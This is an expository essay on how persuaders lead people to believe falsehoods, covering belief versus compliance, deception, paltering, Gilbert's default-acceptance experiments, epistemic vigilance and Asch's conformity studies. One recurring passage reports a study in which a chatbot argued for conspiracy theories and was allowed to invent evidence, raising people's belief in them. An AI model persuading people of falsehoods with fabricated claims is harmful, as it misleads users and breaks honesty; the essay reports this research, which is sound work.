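# Whether a Persuader Can Lead People to Believe Falsehoods, and How Such Cases Are Judged

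## What counts as being led to believe a falsehood

A persuader is a person, a group or an AI system that tries to change what someone else believes. When a persuader presses a false claim, the other person sometimes ends up repeating it. Much of the difficulty in judging such cases is that people can repeat a claim without believing it.

In an invented case, Marta works in a plant whose manager says that a new solvent is harmless, when in fact it damages people's lungs. In her first month, Marta tells a visiting inspector that the solvent is harmless. She doesn't believe it, but the manager has let everyone know that complainers lose their jobs. A year later she tells her sister the same thing over dinner, with nobody from the plant in earshot, and she means it. During that year she acquired a false belief, but nobody could tell when or why from recordings of the two conversations.

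### Belief, credence and acceptance

Philosophers use "belief" broadly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) describes it as the attitude people have when they take something to be the case, whether or not they are thinking about it at the time. People who believe a claim tend to agree with it when they want to give their real opinion and to be surprised if it turns out false, and they rely on it when they make plans. Marta does none of this in her first month, but a year later a bad lung scan would astonish her.

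People also believe claims more or less strongly. A credence is a person's confidence that a claim is true, from 0 (certain it is false) to 1 (certain it is true). Surveys often use a scale of 0 to 100 instead. Credences are usually interpreted through betting. Someone with a credence of 0.75 that a restaurant is open should pay at most 75 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it is open and nothing if it is closed.

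Belief is probably not just credence above some threshold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the case of someone with a ticket in a fair lottery, who may have a credence of 0.9999 that she will lose and still regard the question as open. She may also believe outright that her son is at school, even though she is much less confident of that.

The definition matters when a study reports its results as a number. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), Americans talked with a chatbot about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. They rated the theory before and after on a slider from 0 (definitely false) through 50 (uncertain) to 100 (definitely true). In the first of four experiments, the average rating rose by 13.6 points when the chatbot argued for the theory. Someone who began at 50 and moved by that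 much would end at about 64.

She can hardly be said to believe the theory now, since she still gives it a 36% chance of being false, and 64 is much closer to "uncertain" than to "definitely true". But her credence has become less accurate. A common penalty for forecasts is the square of their distance from the truth, and if the theory is false, her penalty has risen from 0.25 to 0.41. That is a real harm, and across millions of people it could be a large one.

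An average also doesn't show how many people moved or how far. A mean rise of 14 points from 50 could come from everyone moving 14 points, or from 28 people in 100 becoming certain while the other 72 stay at 50. In the experiment by Costello and colleagues, 7% of those who heard the case for the conspiracy moved 40 points or more towards it, so most of the average rise came from smaller shifts.

Acceptance is acting as if a claim were true. A scientist can accept a theory as a basis for research without thinking it literally true. Conversely, someone about to climb a ladder may believe that it is steady but not accept this until she has tested it, because a fall would do her so much harm. A person can decide to accept a claim, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doxastic Voluntarism* (2024), most contemporary philosophers doubt that anyone can believe a claim just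 by deciding to.

Compliance is saying or doing what a persuader wants without believing it. Marta complied in her first month. She could do this without even accepting the manager's claim, since she could reassure the inspector and keep wearing a respirator whenever the manager was out of the room. Internalization is coming to believe the claim a persuader presses, as Marta later did.

The social psychologist Herbert Kelman (2005), in *Interests, Relationships, Identities*, revisited a similar division he had drawn in the 1950s. His "internalization" was narrower, covering only influence that people accept because it fits their own values. He also placed a third process between the two, identification, in which someone adopts a view to maintain a relationship that is part of how she sees herself. Kelman had in mind religious converts and victims of "brainwashing," among others. He thought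 their beliefs had really changed but still depended heavily on outside support. If Marta came to believe the manager's claim out of loyalty to the plant, she might stop believing it after she left her job.

### Four means of influence

Honest argument means offering reasons the persuader believes are true and relevant. It can still leave people with false beliefs, because honest persuaders make mistakes. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, Steffi wrongly thinks there is no philosophy talk on Friday and tells Paul so, and he believes her. Many philosophers would say she misled him without deceiving him.

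On the traditional definition, to deceive is to intentionally cause someone to hold a false belief, while knowing or believing that it is false. A liar whom nobody believes has therefore deceived no one, and calling a case deception implies that someone's belief changed. A person can deceive without saying anything false, or without speaking at all. Kant's example was a man who packs a bag as though for a holiday in order to catch a thief.

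Some philosophers would widen the definition to cover persuaders who have no view about the truth. On this definition, Michael deceives Gertrude if he has no idea whether a bridge is safe but convinces her that it is, and the bridge is dangerous. The wider definition is slightly easier to apply to AI systems because it doesn't require the persuader to have a view about the truth, and it is unclear whether a chatbot believes anything. But it still requires an intention, and it is no clearer whether chatbots have intentions.

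Paltering is deceiving someone with true statements. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2014) describes a negotiator whose company has had ten years of rising sales but expects flat sales next year. She mentions the ten good years, leaves out the forecast, and lets the other side conclude that growth will continue. Predicting growth would have been an outright lie, and keeping quiet while the other side guessed wrong would have been a lie by omission. She palters because she creates the false belief herself, using only facts. About two thirds of the 65 executives in the paper's pilot survey said they paltered in some or most of their negotiations. Marta's manager could palter by announcing that the solvent has never put anyone in hospital, when the damage takes years to show.

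Social pressure works through approval and disapproval. If Marta's colleagues go quiet whenever she mentions her cough, she may stop mentioning it, though nobody has threatened her. Kelman counted the wish for approval, the wish for rewards and the fear of punishment as motives for compliance. Groups can also change minds more legitimately through testimony, meaning any statement offered to another person as true. If twenty colleagues call a solvent harmless, that would normally be some evidence that it is.

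Coercion is influence by threat or force. Kiener, in *Coercion*, describes it as a way of controlling a person's actions and separates it from persuasion for that reason. Most philosophers since Robert Nozick's 1969 article on the subject have concentrated on threats that put pressure on the will, as Anderson (2010), in *The Enforcement Approach to Coercion*, observes. "Say it is harmless or I will fire you" raises the cost to Marta of speaking honestly. It gives her no evidence about the solvent. (If anything it suggests that the manager has something to hide.)

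Philosophers disagree about what counts as coercion. Some think that only wrongful threats coerce, so an employer who says "do your job or I will fire you" isn't coercing anyone. Others include legitimate threats, such as a police officer's order to drop a gun. Kiener also reports a debate over whether strong social expectations can coerce, such as the expectation that someone will donate a kidney to their husband or wife. Manipulation, which is roughly influence by trickery or by exploiting a weakness, overlaps with several of these means, and philosophers dispute its exact definition.

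Real cases mix the four, partly because one persuader often holds several kinds of power at once. Marta's manager can dismiss her, knows more chemistry than she does, and may be someone she likes. One means can also help another work. The threat gives Marta no evidence that the solvent is safe, but once it has silenced everyone who doubted the solvent, she stops hearing complaints, and their absence looks like a reason to think it safe.

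An argument can also mix true and false claims. In the first experiment by Costello and colleagues, the chatbot was allowed to invent evidence, but an automated fact-check rated only about a quarter of its claims supporting the conspiracies as false. People may have been persuaded by the fabricated claims or by the selection of suggestive true ones, and we can't tell which from the average change in belief.

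### Three questions for every case

- Did the person's belief change, or only what the person said?
- What did the work?
- Who is answerable?

The first question comes first because the answer changes what Marta can be blamed for. If she merely complied, she lied to the inspector, and her excuse would be the manager's threat. Had the inspector come a year later, she would have told him the same falsehood in good faith, and any complaint against her would be about how she came to believe it.

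Finding out which factor caused a person's false belief means asking whether the person would have formed it without that factor. Experimenters can remove the threat, the group or the false evidence and run the procedure again. Nobody can rerun Marta's year, so in most cases outside the laboratory the answer depends on comparison with experiments that only partly resemble the case.

Causing someone to believe a falsehood does not by itself make a person answerable for it. The manager did wrong in threatening Marta even if she never came to believe him. Marta had heard her colleagues coughing, so she may share the blame, and theories of blame differ on how to divide it.

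### Evidence that a belief has changed

The obvious way to find out what people believe is to ask them when the persuader can't see the answer. In Kelman's doctoral research, published in 1953, seventh-graders heard a message about comic books that went against their views, then wrote essays giving their opinion. Kelman pressed one group hard to side with the message, using instructions and an attractive reward they were sure to get, and left another group much freer. The first group's essays conformed more to the message, but questionnaires given before and after showed that the second group's attitudes changed more.

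He refined the method in 1958. Black college freshmen listened to a recorded interview about the Supreme Court's school segregation decision, with a speaker who came across as powerful, attractive, credible, or none of these. They then filled in three questionnaires: one under the speaker's surveillance, one with the speaker in mind but no surveillance, and one with neither. This design separates compliance from belief about as directly as a questionnaire can. Agreement with the powerful speaker depended on surveillance, while agreement with the credible speaker persisted without it.

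Participants may still guess what the experimenter hopes to find and respond accordingly, which psychologists call a demand effect. *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* pooled 252 results from 52 studies that openly manipulated cues about the hypothesis. On average, the cues moved answers towards the hypothesis by 0.21 standard deviations, but the effect varied widely. *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* reports on 2,254 people, some of whom learned the hypothesis in advance. Learning it changed what they thought the study was about, but there was no evidence that it changed how they behaved.

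In the first chatbot experiment, 0.21 standard deviations would be about 2.4 points on the slider, while the observed rise was 13.6 points. The comparison is rough because the researchers had screened out people with strong views, which shrinks the standard deviation. Still, politeness could plausibly explain a rise of two or three points, but much less plausibly one of thirteen.

Later behaviour is harder to fake. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that believing a claim typically disposes a person to act as if it were true, so if Marta leaves her respirator off when she is alone, that is evidence of what she believes. But acceptance produces the same behaviour, and she might also leave it off because the day is hot. Fear can also hide a belief completely, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example of a Muscovite in 1937 who thinks Stalin's purges are wrong and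 keeps the opinion private.

Behaviour can lag behind belief even where nobody is afraid. In their fourth experiment, Costello and colleagues asked people to write a mock social media post before and after the conversation. When Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 argued for the conspiracy, participants' belief rose by 23 points, but the share willing to post in its favour rose by only about 9 percentage points, which narrowly missed statistical significance. A researcher who counted only posts would have missed most of the effect. Costello and colleagues also use this gap as evidence against the demand explanation, since a wish to please should have inflated both measures. That argument holds only if a wish to please would affect both measures equally, and people may be more careful about a public post than about a slider.

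A third sign of belief is persistence. If someone still holds a view several months later, after the persuader has left and the threat has ended, it is probably a belief. A view that fades may also have been a belief, because people forget things they sincerely believed, and a belief held for one afternoon can still decide a vote or a signature. Persistence is also not conclusive when the pressure continues, since Marta could go on lying to inspectors for twenty years. Ethics limits how well experiments can test persistence. Costello and colleagues corrected everyone who had heard the case for a conspiracy before letting them leave, so they could not measure how long the uncorrected belief would have lasted.

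Resistance to correction is the most ambiguous sign of the four. A belief can be sincere and still collapse at the first rebuttal. Most theorists take beliefs to be more or less responsive to evidence, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science explains, and on that view it is normal for a belief to give way to good evidence. Some philosophers treat attitudes that resist all evidence, such as certain religious and political convictions, as a different kind of state from ordinary belief. In the first chatbot experiment, a correction lowered belief by 19.2 points, to slightly below where it had started, which is compatible with a real change beforehand. However, participants who had just learned that the chatbot may have lied to them could also guess which answer the researchers now expected. Compliance can also persist after a correction. In her first month, Marta would keep telling the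 inspector that the solvent is harmless even after seeing a toxicology report on it, because the report would not change what she has to say to keep her job.

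## Whether people accept what they are told by default

According to one theory, called default acceptance, understanding a statement includes believing it, and doubting it takes a second step that requires effort. Marta took a year to believe her manager, but on this theory she had already believed him for a moment on her first day. The idea goes back to the seventeenth-century philosopher Baruch Spinoza, who disagreed with René Descartes. Descartes thought that people first understand a claim and then choose whether to believe it, reject it or leave it open. If Spinoza was right, people initially believe a persuader just by understanding him, and have to make an effort to stop. Much of the evidence for Spinoza's view comes from experiments that the psychologist Daniel Gilbert published in 1990 and 1993.

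### Gilbert's experiments

Gilbert, Krull and Malone (1990), in *Unbelieving the Unbelievable*, compared the two views to two ways of running a library. Descartes's librarian reads each new book, then tags fiction red and non-fiction blue, so an untagged book is one that nobody has read. Spinoza's librarian tags only the fiction, which saves work, but a new novel looks like non-fiction until someone reads it. If both librarians finish the job, an outside observer can't tell the systems apart. If they are interrupted, Spinoza's librarian will mistake novels for non-fiction but will never mistake non-fiction for novels.

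Gilbert and his colleagues therefore interrupted 35 students who were trying to learn what they thought was Hopi vocabulary. A screen showed a sentence such as "A twyrin is a doctor" for eight seconds and, after a pause, usually showed the word "true" or "false". On some trials a tone sounded three quarters of a second after this label appeared, and the student had to press a button as fast as possible. Later the students said whether each sentence was true, was false, had appeared without a label, or had not appeared at all.

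In a second experiment, students watched men smile on video and learned whether each man's happiness was real or fake. The interruption was harder this time, since they had to judge whether a tone was high or low. The results were similar:

| Labels recalled correctly | True, no interruption | True, interrupted | False, no interruption | False, interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopi words | 55% | 58% | 55% | 35% |
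| Smiling faces | 60% | 65% | 65% | 35% |

Interruption made people worse at remembering that something was false, but not that something was true, as Spinoza's system predicts. This happened even when students learned that a smile was fake before they saw it.

In a third experiment, students learned facts about an imaginary animal, the glark, and then either judged or speed-read sentences about it without being interrupted. They judged false sentences correctly 75.5% of the time when they had speed-read them about ten seconds earlier, compared with 83.1% when they hadn't. Judging a false sentence twice made them more accurate the second time, so the drop in accuracy came from reading without judging.

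These experiments were small, and each student in the Hopi study saw only two interrupted false sentences. The share of false sentences that students remembered as true rose from 21% without interruption to 33% with it, which narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. Even with interruption, students did not remember most false sentences as true. Forgetting a label is also different from having a belief, since a student who misremembers the label on "A twyrin is a doctor" may have no opinion about twyrins.

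*You Can't Not Believe Everything You Read* (Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone, 1993) studied beliefs closer to those people act on. Participants acted as trial judges and read two crime reports that crawled across a screen, with true statements in black and false ones in red. The false statements made the crime seem worse in one report and milder in the other. Half the participants also had to watch for the number 5 in a stream of digits while the false statements went by. Everyone then recommended a prison term.

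Distracted participants recommended sentences averaging 11.15 years when the false statements made the crime worse and 5.83 years when they excused it, according to the essay collection Read the Sequences. Participants who could concentrate averaged 7.03 and 6.03 years. Statements that everyone knew to be false therefore changed the average sentence by about five years when participants were distracted and by one year when they were not.

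In Gilbert's explanation, people represent a statement as true in the course of understanding it. If they find it false, they must then mark it as false, which takes attention, so a distracted reader may never do so. He thought that believing what we are told might have grown out of perception, where belief plainly comes before doubt, as when a driver swerves to avoid a dog in the road before reasoning about whether the dog is real.

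In *Thinking is Believing* (2014), the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum takes the idea further, arguing that people cannot even consider a claim without believing it. Defenders of the theory also have a reply to the worry about labels. *Belief: Dumb, Cold, & Cynical* points out that the distracted judges did more than misremember colours. They used the false details as premises when they chose a sentence, and being used as a premise is much of what makes something a belief. Still, a gruesome detail might make someone angrier at a defendant even if they don't believe it, and the sentence alone can't show whether they were influenced by anger or belief.

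### Challenges from memory and guessing

Learning that a twyrin is not a doctor tells someone almost nothing, since a twyrin could still be anything else. Hasson, Simmons and Todorov (2005), in *Believe It or Not*, suspected that this explained Gilbert's result. They showed 20 students photographs of people with a statement about each. Some statements were uninformative if false, such as "this person drinks tea for breakfast", while others were informative, such as "this person is a liberal". Interrupting the students made them misremember false statements as true only when knowing they were false was uninformative.

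Their other experiment tested directly whether people can suspend belief. Sixteen students read statements such as "this person thinks that things turn out for the best" and then had to decide quickly whether a string of letters was a word. People recognize a word faster when something has just brought it to mind. The students recognized words like "optimist" in 626 milliseconds after a statement labelled true, 721 milliseconds after one labelled false, and 698 milliseconds when they didn't yet know whether the statement was true. If people accept statements by default, the time for unlabelled statements should have been close to the time for true ones, but it was much closer to the time for false ones.

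What people already know also affects whether they accept a claim by default. Richter, Schroeder and Wöhrmann (2009) found Gilbert's pattern for claims people know little about, such as "toothpaste contains sulfur", but not for claims they know more about, such as "soft soap is edible". In *Plausibility matters*, Vorms, Harris and colleagues (2022) repeated the Hopi experiment with plausible and implausible sentences. Interrupted participants seemed to have stored the implausible ones as false from the start.

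Another objection is that guessing can look like belief. A student who remembers a sentence but has forgotten its label may guess "true", which is the same answer she would give if she had believed the sentence and failed to unbelieve it. *More evidence against the Spinozan model* (Nadarevic and Erdfelder, 2019) describes an experiment by Street and Kingstone in which distraction increased "true" answers when people had to choose between "true" and "false", but not when they could also answer "unsure". Street and Richardson (2015) also found less support for the Spinozan model once they allowed for guessing.

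Nadarevic and Erdfelder separated memory from guessing with a statistical model. On their model, the probability that someone calls a false-labelled statement true is

D(1 − d)a + (1 − D)bg

where D is the chance of recognizing the statement and d is the chance of then remembering its label. If she recognizes the statement but not the label, she guesses "true" with probability a. If she doesn't recognize the statement, she may still guess that she saw it (b) and that it was true (g). Default acceptance is a claim about d: distraction should lower it for false statements and leave it alone for true ones. A raw count of errors can't test this, because a larger a produces the same errors.

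In their experiment with trivia, distraction damaged memory for both the "true" and "false" labels. With Gilbert's Hopi sentences, it damaged memory only for "true", the opposite of what he had reported.

Nadarevic and Bell (2024), in *Remembering the truth or falsity of advertising claims*, used the same approach in a preregistered study of 208 people. One group saw advertising claims that were mostly true and the other saw claims that were mostly false. The groups remembered true and false labels about equally well (62% and 66% in the mostly-true group, 61% and 57% in the mostly-false group), but they guessed differently. When people in the mostly-true group guessed between the two labels, they chose "true" about 70% of the time, compared with about 27% in the other group. People did have a default, and it depended on what they had recently learned about their surroundings.

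Plausibility also works partly through guessing. *Revisiting the Plausibility Effect in Remembering Truth and Falsity* (Ford and Nadarevic, 2025) confirmed that people more often correctly identify plausible statements as true than as false. They guessed based on plausibility, but they remembered a statement's true or false label better when it surprised them.

Later experiments have cast doubt on the role of distraction in the sentencing result. Pantazi, Kissine and Klein (2018), in *The Power of the Truth Bias*, played crime reports to 74 students in Brussels. One voice read the true statements and another read the false ones, and the students knew which was which. The false statements still influenced their judgments of the criminals, and did so as much for students who could concentrate as for those who had to count verbs at the same time. A second experiment, very close to Gilbert's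 original, also found no effect of distraction. These results count against Gilbert's mechanism, which depends on a shortage of attention, and suggest that paying attention does not protect people. The false statements had less influence when they were presented as a list instead of a story.

Default acceptance still has defenders, and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science treated the dispute as open in 2025. Defenders can argue that people believe every claim for a fraction of a second and then tag both the true and the false ones, which memory tests minutes later would not reveal. I don't know of an experiment that rules this out completely, but such a brief belief is of little use to a persuader. It now looks unlikely that people always believe a claim when they understand it and can only stop believing it through effort. A weaker claim survives, which is that people lean towards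 "true" when they know nothing about the subject, have had no warning and have no reason to expect lies.

### When a hearer is entitled to trust

Philosophers who study testimony ask a question related to the psychological one: whether people are right to believe what they hear by default. The answer matters for blame, as in a case where the manager is a skilled liar and Marta, on her first day, simply believes him.

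David Hume, in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), held that testimony deserves trust only because experience has shown that witnesses usually report the facts. How much we trust a witness should therefore depend on how reliable that kind of witness has been. Hume also listed reasons for suspicion, such as witnesses contradicting each other or having an interest in what they say. The manager has an obvious interest in what he says about the solvent. If Marta has no experience of him or of managers like him, she has believed him without enough evidence by Hume's standard, even if most people would have done the same. If he has been honest with her for ten years and lies once, Hume can excuse her for believing him.

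Thomas Reid (1764) replied that nature has given people a tendency to tell the truth and a matching tendency to believe what others tell them. He argued that if trust came from experience, small children would trust least, but in fact they trust most and learn from experience when to hold back. Tony Coady's *Testimony* (1992) added that Hume's programme can't be carried out, because nobody has personally checked more than a tiny fraction of what they have been told. If "experience" includes what other people have observed, the argument is circular, because we know about their observations through their testimony.

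Tyler Burge stated the default most exactly in *Content Preservation* (1993). A person is entitled to accept something intelligible that another person presents as true, unless there are stronger reasons not to. This entitlement doesn't require evidence about the speaker. On this view, Marta did nothing wrong when she believed the manager on her first day. Her belief that the solvent is harmless is false, so it isn't knowledge, but the fault is entirely the manager's. She loses the entitlement once she hears her colleagues coughing.

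Elizabeth Fricker's *Against Gullibility* (1994) objects that such a right permits gullibility. Fricker agreed with Coady that nobody can justify trust in testimony as a whole from scratch. But she held that an adult hearer can still assess a particular speaker on a particular occasion, and should watch for signs that the speaker is insincere or doesn't know what he is talking about. Marta, for example, might watch the manager carefully and find nothing wrong, while her colleague Tom would have believed him even if he had been sweating and contradicting himself. Both would end up with the same false belief, but Fricker could excuse Marta and criticize Tom. Burge's view makes it harder to judge them differently, since neither had a reason for doubt.

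Fricker's position assumes that monitoring can catch liars. If it rarely does, Marta's care made little difference to what she believed, and it is less clear why she should get credit for being careful.

### Epistemic vigilance

Dan Sperber and colleagues (2010), in *Epistemic Vigilance*, argue that people evolved to monitor what they hear. If listeners believed everything, speakers would gain by lying to them. Listeners would then do better to stop listening, and communication would collapse. It hasn't, so listeners must be filtering out enough bad information to make listening worthwhile. They check whether the source is honest and competent, and whether the content fits what they already know. Trust and vigilance can coexist on this view, just as people in a busy street trust strangers not to walk into them but still watch for anyone who might.

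Some of the support comes from children, who by about the age of four prefer to learn new words from an adult who has named familiar objects correctly over one who has called a ball a shoe. Sperber and colleagues replied that the participants in Gilbert's experiments had no knowledge to check the sentences against and nothing to gain from checking. They suggest that a listener accepts what a speaker says provisionally, in order to work out what he means, and that this falls well short of believing him.

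Hugo Mercier, one of the co-authors, developed this into a general case against human gullibility in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020). He posits several checks:

- Plausibility checking compares a claim with existing beliefs and leans towards rejecting it if they conflict.
- Reasoning lets people accept a surprising claim when someone gives them a good argument for it.
- Other checks track how well placed the speaker was to know, whether he has been right before, and how many others independently agree.
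- People also consider whether the speaker's interests match their own, and hold him to account later if he misled them.

He calls the whole system "open vigilance", because its job is to let in useful information as well as to keep out lies.

Mercier argues that people err mostly by believing too little. In experiments on advice, people typically move only about a third of the way from their own estimate to the adviser's, although moving halfway would usually make them more accurate. Mass persuasion often fails too. When Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2018) pooled 49 field experiments on American general elections, their best estimate of the effect of campaign contact and advertising on people's choice of candidate was zero. Maja Adena and colleagues (2015) found that Nazi radio propaganda was most effective in places with a long history of antisemitism and backfired in places without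 one.

Mercier gives three explanations for apparent gullibility. Many false claims spread because they justify what people already want to do. Others appeal to ordinary intuitions, so they pass the checks people apply to what they are told. People also hold many strange beliefs without acting as if they were true. In 2016, for example, a rumour spread that a Washington pizzeria was hiding a child abuse ring. One man went there with a rifle, but others who said they believed the rumour only left one-star reviews.

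I find the point about the pizzeria only partly convincing. It shows that many people's belief was shallow, but a shallow belief can still be false, and people's behaviour often lags behind a real change in what they believe. If beliefs that have no consequences for their holders don't count against Mercier's theory, we overlook a large share of successful deception. The election results are also a special case, because voters hear both sides and usually know which party they prefer, whereas Marta heard one side and knew nothing about solvents.

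### How well the checks work against liars

People are poor at spotting lies from how someone talks. In *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (2006), Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined studies covering more than 24,000 judges. On average, the judges were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They correctly classified 61% of truths and 47% of lies.

These figures mean that hearers gain little by trying to spot lies when most statements are true. Suppose one statement in ten is a lie. Out of 1,000 statements, judges this accurate would pick out 47 of the 100 lies but also call 351 of the 900 truths lies. A statement they called a lie would then have about a 12% chance of being one, up from 10% before they judged it. They would be right about 60% of the time overall, compared with 90% for someone who believed everything.

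According to the communication researcher Timothy Levine's truth-default theory (2014), people presume that others are honest without thinking about it. They are usually right, because most people rarely lie. In a survey of 1,000 American adults that Levine helped to run, 60% reported telling no lies in the previous day, and about 5% of respondents told nearly half of all the lies reported. People stop presuming honesty when something makes them suspicious, such as an obvious motive to lie, a story that contradicts known facts, or a warning from someone else. Gilbert treats understanding a claim and believing it as the same act, but Levine's theory doesn't depend on this.

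Mercier can accept most of this, because demeanour was never among the main checks he describes, and the judges in Bond and DePaulo's studies mostly watched strangers they knew nothing about. Blair, Levine and Shaw (2010) gave some judges background facts to compare with what a speaker said. Those judges averaged 75% accuracy, compared with 57% for judges without the background. Vigilance seems to work reasonably well when hearers have something to check a claim against, but a skilled liar will choose claims they can't check.

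Another weakness is that people often discover a lie only after they have believed it. When Hee Sun Park, Levine and colleagues (2002) asked students how they had last discovered a lie, most had learned the truth later, from other people, physical evidence or a confession. The discovery can ruin the liar's reputation, but by then the victim may have believed the lie for years.

The effect of repetition is harder for the vigilance theory to explain, because hearing the same sentence again gives no new evidence. Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977) asked students to rate the truth of plausible trivia statements on three occasions, two weeks apart. Average ratings of the repeated statements rose from 4.2 to 4.7 on a seven-point scale, whether or not the statements were true. Fazio and colleagues (2015) found that repetition also made claims seem truer when they contradicted what participants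 already knew. Presumably people take familiarity as a sign of truth, which is reasonable if true claims circulate more than false ones, but a persuader can easily make a false claim familiar. A half-point rise near the middle of the scale doesn't amount to belief, however, and Pennycook, Cannon and Rand (2018) found that repetition did not make the claim that the earth is a perfect square seem any truer.

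Kourken Michaelian (2013) used the lie-detection results to challenge the evolutionary argument. He argued that if listeners are this bad at catching liars, their vigilance can't be what keeps communication reliable. Speakers must be honest for some other reason, and the argument for evolved vigilance weakens considerably. Sperber (2013) answered that speakers are honest because they expect listeners to check and to remember. Both could be right about different settings, since fear for one's reputation restrains a neighbour or a colleague much more than a con artist who will soon be gone or a speaker whom nobody can trace.

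### Where the two accounts predict different outcomes

Mercier and the default-acceptance view disagree most clearly about how tired or distracted people respond to claims they find implausible. If people accept claims by default, they should believe more of these claims when tired or distracted, because they lack the energy to reject them. Mercier predicts that they will believe fewer. He argues that people need their more sophisticated checks to accept surprising claims, and that they fall back on what they already think when they can't use those checks. The Hopi experiment by Vorms and colleagues favours Mercier's prediction, although being slightly distracted by a tone is very different from being exhausted.

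The accounts also differ over warnings. If belief comes with comprehension, telling people in advance that a source is unreliable should help only those with enough attention to use the warning afterwards. The students in Gilbert's study, who knew beforehand that a smile was fake and still misremembered it, fit this prediction. If people are vigilant, a warning should change how they take the message from the start. Nadarevic and Bell observed a change in guessing that supports this view, but they measured guesses about labels people had forgotten, so the evidence is weaker than it might seem.

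A vigilant listener should also check harder when a mistake would harm her. On Gilbert's theory, she forms the initial belief regardless, and higher stakes can only help her undo it. None of the experiments above penalized participants for believing a falsehood. One could rerun the sentencing study with participants heavily distracted but paid for accurate judgments. Gilbert would expect the false statements to keep their influence, because participants would still be too distracted to correct them, while Mercier would expect that influence to shrink.

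The accounts agree that a hearer will probably believe a plausible lie she can't check if it comes from someone with a good reputation and no visible motive. They disagree about whether wearing her down first makes her easier to persuade. If Marta already doubts her manager's assurances about the solvent, default acceptance implies that he should repeat them at the end of a double shift, while Mercier's theory implies that this wouldn't help. Captors who deprive prisoners of sleep in order to indoctrinate them are assuming that exhaustion makes people easier to persuade.

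## Group pressure in Asch's line experiments

In experiments published between 1951 and 1956, the psychologist Solomon Asch tested whether a group could sway people even on claims they could easily check. He had groups of students say things that anyone in the room could see were false.

### The procedure and the error rate

*Studies of Independence and Conformity* (Asch, 1956) gives the fullest account of the experiments. A group of about eight male college students sat in a classroom for what the experimenter called a task in judging length. He put two white cards at the front of the room. One had a single vertical line, and the other had three lines numbered 1 to 3, one of which matched it in length. Each student in turn called out the number of the matching line, and the experimenter wrote down the answers without comment. They did this 18 times.

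All but one of the students were confederates who had agreed with the experimenter beforehand on what to say. The real participant sat next to last, so he heard nearly everyone else's answer before giving his own. The confederates answered correctly on the first two trials and on four later ones. On the other 12, the critical trials, they all named the same wrong line, which was 0.75 to 1.75 inches too long or too short. They didn't argue with the participant or act surprised at his answers.

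A control group of 37 students wrote down their answers without hearing anyone else's. They were wrong 0.7% of the time, and 35 of them made no mistakes. The 123 students who faced a majority were wrong on 36.8% of the 12 critical trials. Of these students, 29 (24%) never gave a wrong answer, while 6 (5%) went along with the group every time. Half of the 123 yielded three times or fewer.

More than half of those who ever yielded to the majority had done so by the second critical trial. When Asch gave 19 other students 36 critical trials instead of 12, they were wrong 37.6% of the time, with little change from start to finish. Within a single session, at least, people who resisted the majority early on rarely gave in later.

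### What the participants believed

A participant who gave a wrong answer might have come to believe it, or might only have been going along with the group. Asch interviewed each man straight afterwards and found three kinds of yielding.

In the rarest form of yielding, men insisted that they had always named the line that looked right to them. One of them had agreed with the group on all but one of the critical trials, and he seemed entirely sincere. Asch called this yielding at the level of perception, but he doubted that the lines had looked different to these men. He thought it more likely that they had tried to see what the majority saw, become confused, and adopted its answer without noticing.

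Other men saw the lines correctly but distrusted their own judgment. One 20-year-old, who yielded ten times, had poor physical coordination and was used to doing badly on tests of that kind. He said of his own choices, "Often mine still looked best, but I figured they were right."

The remaining men mostly thought the group was wrong and went along because they were afraid of looking peculiar. One who yielded eight times said it took more effort to give the group's answer than his own. He also said he had figured he was probably wrong, so the categories overlap. Asch did not count the men in each category, although Simply Psychology's *Asch Conformity Experiment* describes those who feared looking peculiar as the most common.

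Some of the men who resisted also came to believe that the majority was probably right, but they reported what they saw because the experimenter had asked them to. The error rate of 36.8% therefore overstates belief change by including men who knew their answers were wrong, and understates it by leaving out men who were persuaded but still answered correctly.

The interviews are imperfect evidence. Men who had yielded at least ten times often remembered yielding only once or twice, and participants who estimated their number of errors guessed four too few on average. The experimenter also asked most of the questions before he revealed the trick, when men who had yielded were on their guard. After revealing it, he showed the men who had yielded often some of the cards they had got wrong, and all of them judged the lines correctly. Any false belief about the lines had gone within about twenty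 minutes. But by then the men knew that the group had been lying, so nobody can tell how long any such belief would have lasted without a correction.

The difference between the groups matters for blame. A man who knew the right answer and gave the wrong one misled the experimenter, though nobody had threatened him, while a man who deferred to the majority gave the answer he thought was true. The second man can still be criticized for presenting other people's opinion as his own observation, because an experimenter who didn't know about the confederates would have counted his answer as an independent judgment.

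### Private answers and allies

To see how much depended on speaking in public, Asch had 14 students arrive "late". The experimenter told them they couldn't join the spoken part and asked them to write down their answers while the others called theirs out. These students were wrong 12.5% of the time. The majority's effect was about two thirds smaller than when students answered aloud, although with 14 people this is a rough estimate.

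The remaining errors do not reliably measure belief. All but one of these students assumed that the experimenter would compare their answers with the group's, so some may still have been afraid of looking foolish.

Having an ally reduced participants' errors about as much as answering privately did. In *Opinions and Social Pressure* (1955), Asch reports that participants made a quarter as many errors when one other person in the room gave correct answers. They liked this partner and said he inspired confidence, but they denied that he was the reason for their independence. When the partner joined the majority after six trials, their errors rose to about the usual level. Their errors rose less when he instead left the room, supposedly to meet the dean.

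A dissenter reduced errors even when he was wrong. In another version, he always chose a line further from the truth than the majority's choice, and errors still fell to 9%.

### Two reasons to follow a group

Deutsch and Gerard (1955), in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*, distinguished two ways a group can affect someone's answers. Normative influence is pressure to meet other people's expectations, for example to avoid ridicule, and it can lead someone to go along with the group without believing it. Informational influence changes what someone believes, because they accept what other people say as evidence about the world.

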